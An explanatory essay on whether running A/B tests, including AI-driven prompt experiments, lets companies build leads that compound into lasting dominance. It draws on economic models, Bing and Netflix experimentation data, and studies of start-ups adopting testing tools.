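# Does experimenting with AI compound into lasting dominance?

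## What it would take for experimentation to compound

An A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the results. Web companies use these tests to choose page layouts, search rankings and ad formats, and AI companies now use them to choose models, prompts and settings. Each winning version a company adopts makes the product slightly better, at least by the measure it has picked.

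Some economists think a lead in testing compounds: a better product attracts more users, more users allow more tests, and rivals fall further behind each year until they give up. Others think the gains are real but fade, or competitors copy them, or there is less and less left to find. The disagreement matters more now that AI developers test this way, since a developer that nobody could catch would have a great deal of power over everyone who depends on its systems.

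### How continuous testing works

Suppose a company has rewritten its AI assistant's system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user types anything. The company wants to know whether the new prompt makes people more likely to return the next day. It randomly assigns users to the old or the new prompt, keeps each person in the same group throughout, and compares how many come back. Because the assignment was random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the prompt. The company adopts the better prompt and tests the next change against it. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a 2020 textbook by Ron Kohavi, Diane Tang and Ya Xu, says large web companies run thousands to tens of thousands of experiments a year.

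AI has made it cheap to come up with things to test. *SAGE* (2026) describes a live AI product where an AI agent reads recent conversations, looks for patterns of failure and writes new prompts. One to three of these pass a clinical review and are tested on users alongside the current prompt for about 48 hours, long enough to measure next-day return. Candidates that do worse on checks for safety and sycophancy are dropped, and the best remaining one replaces the current prompt if it performs better. Each run of the agent costs about $66 and takes an hour, so the two-day wait for user data is what limits how often the cycle can repeat.

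Ideas are therefore easy to produce, but users to test them on are scarce. In *A/B Agent* (2026), where an AI agent devises changes to industrial recommendation systems, each round uses 10% of live traffic for the test and another 10% as a control group, so five simultaneous tests would use all the users unless the company overlapped them. By a standard rule of thumb, the number of people in each group should be about 16 times the variance of the measure, divided by the square of the difference the company hopes to detect. If 5% of visitors buy something, detecting a rise to 5.25% takes roughly 120,000 people per group and detecting a rise to 5.05% takes about 3 million, so a start-up with 50,000 users has too few for either test.

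This is the clearest reason to expect big organizations to learn faster than small ones. It is also a reason to expect their advantage to taper, because detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users.

### Three claims that people run together

It is easy to slide from "testing pays" to "testing gives a lead" to "the lead grows by itself". Each needs its own evidence.

Testing is worthwhile if an organization that runs tests and adopts the winners ends up with a better product than it would have had otherwise. That compares the organization with its own past. A/B tests are very good at measuring the gain from one change at a time, but less good at measuring the total gain from many changes. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports a series of tests, most of them lasting 7 to 14 days, comparing new versions of the coding assistant with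 the version then in use. Copilot's developers declined to multiply the gains from successive phases into one cumulative figure, because the phases had different control groups, durations and users. Many accounts of compounding multiply gains in this way.

If all the companies in a market test equally well, all their products improve and nobody gets ahead, so a company gains a lead only by testing better than its rivals. For that lead to grow by itself, being ahead must also make the company's next improvements come faster, by enough to outweigh whatever helps rivals catch up.

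### A simple model of a lead

A small equation makes the difference precise. It is an illustration, and its numbers come from no company's data. Measure the leader's advantage over its closest rival in any convenient unit, and let it change from one period to the next like this:

**next period's lead = (1 + f − s) × this period's lead + e**

Here *f* is the extra learning that the lead itself brings, for instance because more users allow more precise tests. *e* is what the leader gains each period by outspending its rivals, and *s* is the share of the lead that disappears each period. The lead shrinks through spillover when rivals imitate a feature, read a published paper, hire away an engineer or train on the outputs of the leader's model. It also shrinks through decay, when a discovery loses its value because competition or conditions have changed, even if nobody copied it.

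Set *e* at 1 and *s* at 0.4, start from no lead at all, and vary only *f*:

| Extra learning (*f*) | Lead after 5 periods | After 20 | After 50 | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 4.1 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 57 | 1,164 | nowhere |

When *f* is smaller than *s*, the lead is bounded. It settles at *e* divided by (*s* − *f*) and lasts only as long as the leader keeps outspending everyone. When *f* is larger than *s*, the lead compounds. The leader learns faster than its rivals because it is ahead, and the gap widens without limit.

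After five periods the three leads look much alike. All of them have grown every period, so a growing lead is weak evidence of compounding. A better test is whether the lead would keep growing if the leader stopped outspending its rivals. With *f* at 0.1, half the lead would be gone in two periods. With *f* at 0.3, half would be gone in six to seven periods. With *f* at 0.5, the lead would keep growing by 10% a period.

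A bounded lead can still be very large. With *f* at 0.39, the lead settles at 100, and a rival that far behind may well leave the market. Durable dominance, meaning a position that rivals cannot erode over many years even with heavy investment, therefore does not require compounding.

The equation also treats *f*, *s* and *e* as constants, and they probably aren't. If a lead brings in revenue that pays for more experiments, then some of what looks like *e* is really *f*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models such a loop for AI research, where better AI pays for the computing power that improves AI further. But *f* may shrink as a product approaches the best it can be, so a lead can compound for a while and then level off.

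### Hagiu and Wright's theory of data-enabled learning

The most useful theory of *f* comes from the economists Andrei Hagiu of Boston University and Julian Wright of the National University of Singapore. They study data-enabled learning, in which a company improves its product with data from its use. A/B test results are one kind of usage data, and the reasoning carries over to them wherever more users mean more tests or more precise ones. But a winning test usually becomes a feature that rivals can see, while a log of what users did stays private.

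*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models an incumbent and an entrant competing over infinitely many periods. Each company's product has a stand-alone value, plus a value from learning that rises with the number of customers it has served, up to a ceiling. The companies compete on price and may sell below cost to win customers. In the basic version, one company wins every period, and each win makes the next one easier.

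In this model, the company with more data does not always win. The winner is the one whose product would offer customers more total value if it kept winning, with later periods discounted. Suppose, for example, that two products are equal apart from learning. The incumbent has learned everything it can, which is worth 10 per period to each customer. The entrant has learned nothing yet but has a better algorithm, which will take it to 6 after one period with customers and to 12 after two. If value next period counts for 0.9 of value today, the entrant's stream is worth as much as a steady 10.3 per period. It takes the whole market immediately, by charging so little that customers accept a worse product. If next period counts for only 0.8, the stream is worth 8.6 and the incumbent keeps every customer. The model puts no limit on how much money the entrant can lose along the way, but real entrants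 need investors to cover those losses, which favors the incumbent.

How much a firm gains from learning depends on whose data improves whose product. With pooled learning, data from all users improves the product for everyone, as when traffic reports from many drivers improve a map. With per-user learning, a customer's data improves the product only for that customer, as when a thermostat learns one household's habits. Per-user learning makes existing customers reluctant to leave, since they would have to train a rival's product from scratch, but it doesn't help win new ones. In the model, the condition for winning the market is the same in both cases, but the winner earns more from pooled learning because customers under per-user learning can see that they are locking themselves in and demand a lower price.

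Whether experimentation compounds also depends on the shape of the learning curve. Hagiu and Wright analyze an S-shaped curve, where a product gains nothing until it has some minimum of data, then improves steadily, then stops improving. Suppose a technical advance cuts the amount of data that two competing companies need. If neither has reached the rising part of the curve, as in a young market, the advance favors the leader because its head start becomes useful sooner. If both are already climbing, as in a more mature market, it favors the company behind because the leader reaches the ceiling sooner and keeps its lead for less time.

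Customers' expectations can also protect an incumbent. If a cloud product improves while people are using it, each customer has a reason to pick whatever everyone else will pick. When customers assume that others will stay with the incumbent, they treat the entrant as if it were always one period further behind than it is, so the incumbent can keep a market that the entrant would have served better. Hagiu and Wright show that combining pooled and per-user learning produces this coordination problem even when the products are free and anyone can switch. They think Google probably benefits from it in web search, the market where economists have tested the theory most directly.

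### Why a data loop is usually weaker than a network effect

Claims about unbeatable data often borrow their force from ordinary network effects, where a product becomes more valuable because other people are on it. A telephone or a marketplace works like this. In an article for the economics consultancy Oxera, Hagiu and Wright, in *Data-enabled learning*, give four reasons why loops that run through data are usually weaker:

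- A challenger can often buy data or write a better algorithm. The only way to match a social network is to get the people.
- The benefit of more data may run out after a fairly small number of customers. An extra user of a marketplace still helps the others when there are already millions.
- Customers seldom know that a product improves with use, so expectations do less to protect the incumbent.
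- The company has to keep working at it, collecting and cleaning data and improving its algorithms, while a network keeps creating value when its owner does nothing.

*Is knowledge power?*, a companion article by Hagiu and Wright, adds conditions that fit the lead equation. Some lower *f*. Smart thermostats learn a household's preferences quickly, so Nest's early start did not prevent strong competition from Ecobee and Honeywell. In other products, data hardly matters. People buy televisions for the picture, so a set gains little from being good at suggesting programs. Other conditions raise *s*. Data becomes outdated, rivals copy visible improvements, and substitute data becomes available. Speech recognition systems once had to learn each speaker's voice, but after researchers trained them on existing databases, having recordings from private users became much less valuable.

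Driver assistance is one exception. Moving a system from 90% to 99.99% accuracy takes far more driving data than reaching 90% did, but it is also worth far more, because lives depend on the rare cases. Accuracy gains can level off while the value to users is still rising steeply, so anyone who argues from diminishing returns has to specify whether they mean accuracy or value to users.

Hagiu later applied the comparison to generative AI in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (2024), pointing out that a language model customized for one business improves as its employees use it, which makes it harder for the business to switch providers. But challengers can use public data sets and openly available models to compete with an incumbent, unless the incumbent has truly unique customer data, which Hagiu considers rare.

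### Learning curves, and the case for permanent dominance

Economists have asked the same question about manufacturing, where costs fall as a company produces more, so one with an early lead in sales can undercut its rivals and extend that lead. Cabral and Riordan (1994), in *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing*, developed the standard model, with two sellers and a sequence of buyers. They distinguished increasing dominance, where the leader is likelier than its rival to make the next sale, from "increasing increasing dominance", where the leader's chances improve as its lead lengthens. Only the second resembles compounding. They proved that both hold if companies care either very little or very much about the future. They also constructed examples in which neither holds, so a learning curve doesn't guarantee that the leader pulls away, even in manufacturing.

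Such leads can also close, because costs can fall only so far. Once the leader's costs are near their minimum, more production barely lowers them, while the follower's costs still fall with every sale. As long as the follower sells something each period, it eventually catches up.

*Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) makes the strongest formal case that data can create a barrier rivals cannot cross. In its model, two companies take turns deciding how much to invest in quality, and information about users makes each improvement cheaper. From almost any initial difference in quality, the market tips toward monopoly, and the weaker company never regains more than a negligible share. It stops investing because the leader could match any improvement at lower cost. The leader then invests less too, because it no longer faces serious competition. Hiring away the leader's engineers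 does not help the weaker company, because the data stays behind. The leader can also carry its advantage into other markets where the same data is useful.

In this case, dominance lasts because the rival quits, even though the lead doesn't grow forever. This depends on Prüfer and Schottmüller's stated assumption that quality has no upper limit. They write that if quality had a ceiling, the follower would catch up much as it does on a factory's learning curve.

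The answer also depends, less obviously, on whether companies can compete on price. In Hagiu and Wright's model, an entrant gets in by undercutting the incumbent, but in Prüfer and Schottmüller's, companies compete only by investing in quality. Many digital products are already free, which leaves an entrant little room to go lower. Hagiu and Wright note that if prices were stuck at zero, customers who can switch freely would compare only what the products offer today, ignoring any promised improvements. On paper, the case for permanent dominance looks strongest to me for a free service with no natural limit on quality, though a rival with rich investors can still offer a better product at a loss.

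The case for permanent dominance is therefore strongest for a free service whose quality has no natural limit, though a rival with rich investors can still offer a better product at a loss.

Writers on AI tend to make the same case less formally. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a circle in which more users produce more data, which improves the AI and attracts more users. It calls this a substantial barrier to entry but doesn't estimate how strong any of the links are. Bohnsack and de Wet (2025), in *AI is the Strategy*, expect advantage to go to companies whose AI agents run the business and adapt it continuously. *The Memory Wars* (2025) predicts winner-take-all markets for assistants that remember their users. By Hagiu and Wright's reasoning, memory alone doesn't justify that prediction, because it is per-user learning, which helps keep existing customers but does nothing to attract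 new ones. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, makes a more careful argument from competition policy, using Google's illegal search monopoly as a case study. In that argument, the barrier comes from controlling how future data is generated and who can access it, so some of the advantage that the other accounts attribute to learning comes from exclusion.

Evidence from current AI markets is mixed. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, lists "durable leadership through cumulative learning" among the risks in the market for general AI models. It also reports that the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and that a place in that group lasts only a few months. These figures suggest a high *s*, but they are weaker evidence about the very top of the market, since a company can lose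 its place to a cheaper rival and still have the most capable model.

### Four questions for any case

Theory alone can't settle whether *f* exceeds *s*. That takes evidence from particular markets, on four questions.

1. **How large is the return?** The return to experimentation is the improvement in a chosen measure that an organization gets from running tests and adopting the winners. If it is small, the rest hardly matters. The measure needs checking too, since clicks or next-day visits may rise while the thing the organization cares about does not.
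2. **Does the lead speed up learning?** The evidence has to show that being ahead makes the next gain larger or quicker. A leader that learns faster only because it spends more has a high *e*, and a richer rival could match it.
3. **How fast do gains fade or spread?** Copying, staff moves, publication and stale data all count here, and so does whatever the leader can do to slow them down.
4. **Who captures the gains?** It may be the company that ran the tests, its customers, its rivals, or the platform on which it ran them. In Hagiu and Wright's basic model, customers gain nothing from what the winner goes on to learn, because the winner charges for every improvement beyond what the loser could offer.

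## Microsoft Bing: what its A/B tests were worth

In 2012 an employee working on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested a new way of displaying ad headlines. Writing the code would take only a few days, but the program managers had hundreds of proposals and gave this one a low priority. It waited for more than six months, until an engineer noticed how little work it needed and ran an A/B test. Within hours revenue rose enough to set off an alert that usually means a bug. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that the new headlines raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without hurting Bing's main measures of user experience, and that no other idea in Bing's history had earned as much.

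Ron Kohavi ran Microsoft's experimentation team, which by 2017 had more than 80 people and helped run hundreds of tests on any given day. Bing tested about 80% of the changes its staff proposed. The number of tests grew rapidly once the platform let each user take part in many at once, because the same number of users could then support more tests.

At Google and Bing, only 10% to 20% of tests gave positive results, and experts were bad at guessing which ones would. Microsoft spent more than $25 million on showing Facebook and Twitter content beside Bing's search results, with almost no effect on engagement or revenue. Slight changes to the shades of blue, green and black in the results page's text, which most people would never notice, were worth over $10 million a year. The designers didn't believe it, so the team repeated the test on 32 million users and got similar results.

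### The A/B testing problem

If nobody can tell in advance which ideas are good, a company has to decide how to spread its users across them. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, named this the A/B testing problem, and later published a revised version of the work as *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020). Their model has four parts:

1. The company has a stock of ideas. Each has a true quality, meaning the amount by which it would raise some chosen measure, and this can be negative. The company doesn't know the quality of any particular idea, but past tests show how quality varies from one idea to the next.
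2. It has a fixed number of users to divide among the ideas, and it can leave some ideas untested.
3. Each test returns the idea's true quality plus a random error. The typical size of the error is σ/√*n*, where *n* is the number of users in the test and σ reflects how much users differ from one another.
4. The company adopts as many ideas as it likes. Its total gain is the sum of their true qualities.

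After the tests, the company combines each idea's result with what it knows about ideas in general, and adopts the idea if the resulting estimate of its true quality is above zero. Deciding how to divide users among the ideas is harder, and the best division depends on whether most of the value comes from ordinary ideas or from a few extremely valuable ones.

Azevedo and colleagues found that how a company with few users should test its ideas depends on whether the distribution of the ideas' effects has a finite third moment. The third moment is the average of the cubed effect sizes. If that average settles down as more ideas come in, the third moment is finite, and the company should choose some of its ideas and give each a large test. If rare, very large effects keep pushing the average up, the third moment is infinite, and the company should test every idea, however small the tests.

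To see where the line comes from, suppose the chance that an idea's effect exceeds some size *x* falls in proportion to *x*^(−α). The smaller α is, the fatter the tail, and the third moment is finite only when α is above 3. Suppose also that a start-up runs small tests and adopts only ideas that score far above the noise, say seven times the typical error. A test with more users has a smaller error, so smaller outliers also pass the cutoff. The total value of the ideas above the cutoff is proportional to *n*^((α−1)/2), where *n* is the number of users in the test. At α = 3 the exponent is 1, so doubling the users doubles the value. Above 3, doubling the users more than doubles the value, so it is better to concentrate them in fewer tests, while below 3 it less than doubles the value, so it is better to spread them over more tests.

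The approximation applies only to small tests. In a very large test, one more user adds little value whatever the shape of the tail, because extra data mostly helps with close decisions, where a wrong choice does little harm. Doubling the size of a very large test cuts the value of one more user to a quarter.

*The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up paper, derives a formula for the value of a test when idea quality follows a bell curve, which has thin tails. In its example, a chain of 1,000 shops or other business units tests ideas that lower revenue by 5% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Before counting the cost of the test, trying an idea in 10 units is worth about 0.013% of revenue. Trying it in 100 is worth 0.26%, nearly 20 times as much, and trying it in all 1,000 is worth 0.40%. Perfect knowledge of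 the idea's effect would be worth 0.42%. The value of testing therefore follows the S-shaped learning curve that Hagiu and Wright analyzed.

### Nearly 1,500 tests

To find out which case applied to Bing, Azevedo and colleagues collected tests of changes to search ranking and the user interface. Their 2018 draft starts from 1,505 experiments and keeps 1,466 after further checks. The average test had about 19.4 million users and lasted 11 days. The main measure was the success rate, the share of a person's searches in which they found what they wanted, judged by their behavior.

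Nearly all the effects were tiny. The average measured change was 0.001%, with a standard deviation of 0.063%. But the best result was a gain of 1.525%, about 24 standard deviations above the average, which would practically never happen if the effects followed a bell curve. Microsoft valued a 1% gain in success at hundreds of millions of dollars.

After removing the effect of random error, Azevedo and colleagues estimated α at 1.15. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, estimated it at 1.31. Both figures are far below the dividing line of 3. At 1.31, an effect twice as large is about two and a half times as rare, compared with eight times at 3. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, quotes a later version of the research as finding that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains. In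 a set of this size, 2% is about 30 ideas.

I would not attribute Bing's fat tail to bugs. Azevedo and colleagues threw out every test that showed signs of trouble, and their 2019 article cites other researchers who found fat tails at Facebook and eBay. There are still good reasons to doubt a tail estimated from so few large results, because Bing's experiments regularly had faults and a handful of faulty ones could make a thin tail look fat.

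A more serious limit is that the result depends on the measure. The 2018 draft estimates α at about 4, on the thin-tailed side, for two measures of long-run engagement that Bing's engineers considered more important. Tests rarely move those measures by a detectable amount, so Bing made most decisions on short-run proxies such as the success rate. The case for many small tests is therefore strongest for the measures that matter less to the company, while a large user base may be worth a good deal more for the long-run ones.

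### What extra users add

According to the estimates in the 2018 draft, a test on 1 million users captures 75% of the value of a test on 20 million, so a company with twenty times as many users gains only a third more from testing the same idea. The smallest test in the data had 2 million users, so the 75% is extrapolated from the fitted curve. Extrapolating to a start-up with 50,000 users is even less certain.

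Extra users were worth far less for testing than the average suggests. If a 1% gain in success is worth $100 million a year, roughly the scale Azevedo and colleagues use, then a year of one person's searches, used for testing, was worth about $9 on average, but one more person-year would have added about 60 cents. A search engine earned about $28 a year from each user. Extra users still had some value for testing because each improvement reaches hundreds of millions of people.

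Extra ideas were worth much more. Adding one idea to the program would have brought in 93% as much as the average test, even though it took users from the other tests. In the later version that the newsletter quotes, testing 20% more ideas with the same users raises the total gain by 17.05%, compared with 18.49% in the draft. These estimates assume the extra ideas are as good as the existing ones, and some evidence from Bing supports that. In some areas, reviewers rejected about 20% of ideas before any live test, and their scores were poor predictors of how ideas performed with real users.

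To see the effect of scale when big wins are rare, suppose 2% of ideas are large wins and a test always detects them.

| Ideas tested | Large wins expected | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 36% |
| 100 | 2 | 13% |
| 200 | 4 | 2% |

The chance of finding no wins is 0.98 raised to the number of ideas tested. A company that tests 50 ideas a year will go without a win about one year in three, which could be fatal for a start-up. A company that tests 200 will find more wins on average and almost never go a year without one.

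But the wins add up without making later wins come sooner. If one company tests 100 ideas a year and its rival tests 50, the first gets ahead by one large win a year on average. After ten years it is ten wins ahead, provided nobody copies them and their effects don't fade. This lead is *e* in the previous section's equation, the part that comes from outspending rivals, and it stops growing if the rival starts testing 100 ideas a year too. Percentage gains do multiply on paper, so two gains of 12% make 25.4%, but the rival's gains multiply in the same way.

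This is partly built into the model, which adds up the gains and treats testing as a single round, so the results of one round can't suggest better ideas for the next. Some evidence suggests that learning along the way helps. In *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation*, Mao and Bojinov (2021) studied seven months of tests at LinkedIn, where teams release a new version to more and more people through a series of experiments. They estimate that working in stages added a further 20% improvement in one of the company's main metrics. This would make a lead compound only if companies that are further ahead gained more from it, and a study of one company can't settle whether they do.

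### Returns across Netflix's programs

Netflix runs thousands of tests a year, and its researchers have published the closest thing to a check on the Bing results. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) applied the same model to three of the company's testing programs. They fitted a bell curve to the effects in each, which assumes thin tails. Most effects clustered around zero, as at Bing.

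In the program they studied most closely, returns diminished rapidly with more users but slowly with more ideas. With 250 million users available and no cost per test, the best plan was to run several orders of magnitude more tests than Netflix did, each with far fewer than the usual several million users. With a fixed cost per test, the best number of tests was still at least several times the actual number.

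This is consistent with the dividing line, which favors a few large tests when tails are thin, because that advice is for companies short of users and Netflix had plenty. With a bell curve, one test size gets the most value out of each user. A company with enough users to test all its ideas at that size or larger gains less and less from additional users, and eventually nothing.

Small companies may be at a disadvantage when ideas are plentiful. Bing and Netflix were short of ideas, but a company whose AI agents can easily write new prompts may be short of users instead, with more ideas than it can test at the ideal size. With thin tails, doubling its users would then double its total gain. With tails as fat as Bing's, the small-test formula implies that doubling the users would add only about 11%. Having plenty of ideas could therefore restore the advantage of a large user base, but only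 in products where most of the value comes from ordinary improvements.

Sudijono and colleagues qualify their advice by warning that the average quality of ideas may fall as a program expands, and that every adopted change makes the product more complicated, a drawback that is hard to measure. They also calculated that if the three programs shared the 250 million users, the first should get 112 million, the second 89 million and the third 49 million. No program should get all the users, because each program's returns flatten as it gets more of them.

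Much of the return also depends on how a company decides what to adopt. The usual rule is to adopt a change only if chance alone would produce a result that good less than 5% of the time. In simulations based on Netflix's data, that rule could forfeit nearly 80% of the possible gains. It made sense only if adopting an idea cost about as much as a year's work by several engineers or data scientists, or if the company weighed losses about 60 times as heavily as gains. Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2021) also concluded that the 5% rule was far from optimal in Amazon's supply chain.

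Fat tails change this advice. Under the 2019 estimates for Bing, if adopting an idea cost nothing, the best rule would accept results that chance alone would produce up to 32% of the time. If adoption costs as much as a 0.01% gain in quality is worth, the cutoff falls to 0.85%, which is stricter than the usual rule. When most ideas do almost nothing, even a small cost can make a modest-looking winner not worth adopting.

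### Why winning tests look better than they are

If a company tests 1,000 changes that do nothing, under the 5% rule it will adopt about 50 of them, all of which appear to have helped. Adding up their measured gains will show a large improvement in a product that hasn't improved. Real programs include some good ideas, but their total gains are still overstated, to a lesser degree, because a change is more likely to win when chance inflates its measured gain. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse.

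The remedy is to shrink each estimate toward what is typical. If true gains follow a bell curve, every estimate should shrink by the same proportion. If their distribution has fat tails, modest estimates should shrink a great deal and extreme ones much less, since an extreme result is more likely to be real. The 2019 figures imply that in a typical Bing test with 20 million users, a measured gain of 0.054% suggests a true gain of about 0.01%, while a measured gain of 0.081% suggests about 0.05%. The likely gain is therefore five times as large when the measured gain is only 50% larger.

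Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* that running more tests doesn't solve the problem. The bias depends on the number of users in each test, so a thousand small tests give a precise but still biased estimate. Their solution at Netflix is to split the users in each test into groups, choose the winner using some of the groups, and measure its gain on the rest. They used this method on 123 past tests to compare rules for adopting changes, and estimated that a new rule, which Netflix then adopted, would have raised the cumulative return by 33%.

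The problem is common at large companies. *Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024), from Amazon, showed that standard estimates can significantly overstate what a product group has achieved, and so send money to the wrong teams. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, uses past experiments to decide how far to shrink new results, but leaves very large effects almost unchanged.

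Any claim about how much a company has improved in total through testing needs this correction. It matters most for companies that follow the advice to run many small tests, because their measurements are the noisiest. The methods are public, so a rival can read how Netflix or Meta decides what to adopt, but it needs a history of its own tests to apply them well.

### Bing's revenue and market share

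Kohavi and Thomke write that Bing found dozens of revenue-related changes to make each month, which together raised revenue per search by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, revenue per search would multiply by 2 to 6 over eight years. Kohavi and Thomke don't appear to have corrected the annual figure for changes that tested well by chance, and both had reasons to think well of testing, so the true contribution may be smaller. They credit these changes, along with hundreds a month that improved user satisfaction, as the major reason Bing became profitable.

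Revenue per search is a poor guide to dominance, however. The 2012 headlines earned Microsoft more from people who were already using Bing, but gave nobody a new reason to use it. Worse search results can even raise revenue and Bing's share of searches at first, because people search again and click on more ads, but eventually those people give up and leave. Bing's managers therefore decided to aim for fewer searches per task and more tasks per user.

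Bing's share of US searches on personal computers rose from 8% in 2009, the year it launched, to 23% by 2017. Harry Shum, who ran Bing's research and development, described a steady rise on Bing's blog in 2013. Nobody can run an A/B test on a whole company, so how much of that growth came from testing is unknown. Microsoft also made Bing the default search engine in its own browser, which would have brought in users regardless of the test results.

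Bing nearly tripled its share of searches on personal computers over the same years, even though Google was also running more than 10,000 experiments annually and had many more users to run them on. If a larger user base made testing compound strongly, Bing should have lost ground. Its gain suggests that the extra learning from Google's size was modest or that other advantages outweighed it.

Some of what Microsoft learned also became common practice. In 2008 an employee suggested opening Hotmail in a new tab when people clicked its link on the MSN home page. In a test on about 900,000 British users, the change raised clicks on the home page by 8.9%, and a later test in the United States gave similar results. The change took a few lines of code, and anyone visiting the site could see it. By 2017 many other websites, including Facebook and Twitter, were opening links the same way.

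Bing did not overtake Google either. After eight years of heavy testing, it still handled less than a quarter of searches on American personal computers. People stay with a search engine because of habit and default settings as well as its quality.

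## Start-ups that began A/B testing

Microsoft and Netflix built their own testing systems and had millions of users to test on. A start-up can rent similar software from companies such as Optimizely, and so can its rivals. Start-ups are therefore good for studying what testing is worth when everyone has access to it.

The largest study of A/B testing by start-ups is *Experimentation and Startup Performance* (2019), by Rembrand Koning of Harvard and Sharique Hasan and Aaron Chatterji of Duke. They followed 35,918 technology start-ups every week from April 2015 to July 2018. All were at least a year old and had some web traffic when the study began.

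### Who was testing

The study joined three commercial databases. Crunchbase lists start-ups with their founders and funding, and SimilarWeb estimates each website's weekly page views. BuiltWith scans websites and records when software appears on them or disappears. Koning and colleagues counted a company as testing in any week when BuiltWith detected one of 11 tools made specifically for A/B testing.

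At the start of the study, 7.6% of the companies had an A/B testing tool. In total, 16.75% had one at some point, but many didn't keep it. Optimizely, which accounted for more than half of all testing, ended its free plan in December 2017, and hundreds of companies stopped using it. By the last week, only 6% had any testing tool.

This method detects whether a company has testing software installed, but not whether it runs tests. A company that built its own system counts as not testing, and one that installed Optimizely but doesn't use it counts as testing. Both errors would tend to make testing look less useful than it is.

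Only 13% of small start-ups without outside funding used A/B testing tools, compared with 25% of more established ones with investors, according to *Scientific approach to testing ideas helps startups fail and scale faster* (2021), a Duke University news release.

### How much testing helped

Companies with a testing tool had about 16 times as many page views as those without one. Testing doesn't explain most of that gap, because successful companies buy more software of every kind. Koning and colleagues therefore accounted for other explanations one at a time. The draft presents their logarithmic estimates directly as percentages, which works only for small numbers, so the last column converts them to percentages.

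| What the comparison allows for | Estimate | Extra page views |
|---|---|---|
| The week only | 2.80 | about 16 times as many |
| Also lasting differences between companies | 0.46 | 59% |
| Also the number of other web tools in use | 0.118 | 13% |
| Also each company's own growth trend | 0.085 | 9% |

The second row compares each company with itself before and after it adopted a testing tool, which removes the influence of anything fixed about the company, such as its location or original idea. The third row accounts for the fact that growing companies tend to add payment software, analytics and testing tools at about the same time. Koning and colleagues summarize the result as 11% more page views.

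The timing fits the idea that testing caused the gain. Adopters were not pulling ahead in the year before they installed a tool, and the benefit took about a year to appear. As a check, Koning and colleagues ran the same analysis on online font libraries, which should do almost nothing for traffic, and found no effect once they allowed for the number of other tools.

None of this rules out other changes that coincide with adopting or dropping the tool. A start-up might hire a talented product manager who installs Optimizely and also improves the product in ten other ways, and a comparison with the company's own past would attribute all the gains to testing. A company in trouble might also cancel its subscriptions shortly before its traffic collapses, which would make the weeks without testing look worse than they should.

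Page views are also a proxy metric, since a start-up needs paying customers. Koning and colleagues found gains of between 1.4% and 5.5% in pages per visit, time on site and money raised from investors, but had no revenue data.

### Why the published figure is so much larger

*Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2022), the journal version, reports that performance improves by 30% to 100% after a year of A/B testing, roughly three to nine times the draft's headline figure.

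Timing accounts for little of the difference. The 11% is an average over all the weeks in which a company had a tool, including the first few months, when not much happened. But the draft's estimate of the gain after one year was only about 8%.

The more likely reason is a change in what the comparison holds constant. In the draft, the estimate that allows only for lasting differences between companies is 59%, well inside the published range, but it drops out of that range when the number of other tools is also held constant. The published figures probably come from comparisons that don't adjust for those tools, or adjust for them less.

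It is reasonable to argue against subtracting the effects of other software a company adopts. If a test shows that a new checkout page sells more, the company may then buy better payment software, and removing the effect of that software removes part of what testing achieved. But without that adjustment, font libraries appeared to raise traffic too. Hundreds of companies also gave up Optimizely when the free plan ended, which is odd if the tool was on its way to doubling their traffic.

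About 10% therefore looks like the safer estimate for a typical adopter. The larger figures may apply to companies that reorganized how they make decisions. The 2022 article argues that many start-ups did this, using tests as part of a broader strategy, not just for small adjustments.

### Failing faster and growing larger

Outcomes varied widely around the average gain. After adopting a tool, a company was 1.4 percentage points more likely to have a week with over 100,000 page views, a level that only about one start-up in 20 reached. It was also 0.7 points more likely to have a week with no page views, which Koning and colleagues treat as a sign of failure.

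Adopters also launched 9% to 18% more products. Koning and colleagues counted launches from news headlines containing "launches" or "introduces", and only for the 13,186 companies that already had funding. The increase falls to 9% when the count is capped at ten launches per company, so about half of it came from a few very prolific companies.

Companies benefited more from A/B testing if they were older or if their founders had worked at other start-ups. The estimates below are based on the draft's results for the 14,238 companies with data on their founders.

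| Company's age | Change in page views, founders new to start-ups | Change in page views, one earlier start-up | Change in chance of a week with no page views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | −7% | +2% | +5 points |
| 4 years | +2% | +12% | +3 points |
| 7 years | +17% | +29% | about zero |

The loss for the youngest companies is small enough to be due to chance, but the rise in failures is not. Koning and colleagues explain the rise by how older and younger companies use tests. An older company usually has a product that people want, and tests help to improve it. A young one is still looking for such a product, and repeated tests may show that none of its ideas work. Its founders can then stop early and try something else, which is better than spending three more years on ideas that will fail.

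That may well be right, but a young company misled by its tests would look the same in this data. The median start-up began the study with about 1,600 page views a week. Even if every view came from a different person, it would need about three years to detect a rise in its purchase rate from 5% to 5.25%. Adopters had far more traffic, but they too could reliably detect only large effects. That matters less if a few ideas are worth much more than the rest, as at Bing. Researchers would have to find out what the founders did next before they could tell a wise exit from a mistaken one.

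The evidence on founders' experience is weaker than the draft's abstract suggests, and is "only modest" in the draft's own words. Each earlier start-up on a founder's record added about 10% to the gain in page views, but experienced founders didn't launch significantly more products, fail faster or reach 100,000 views more often.

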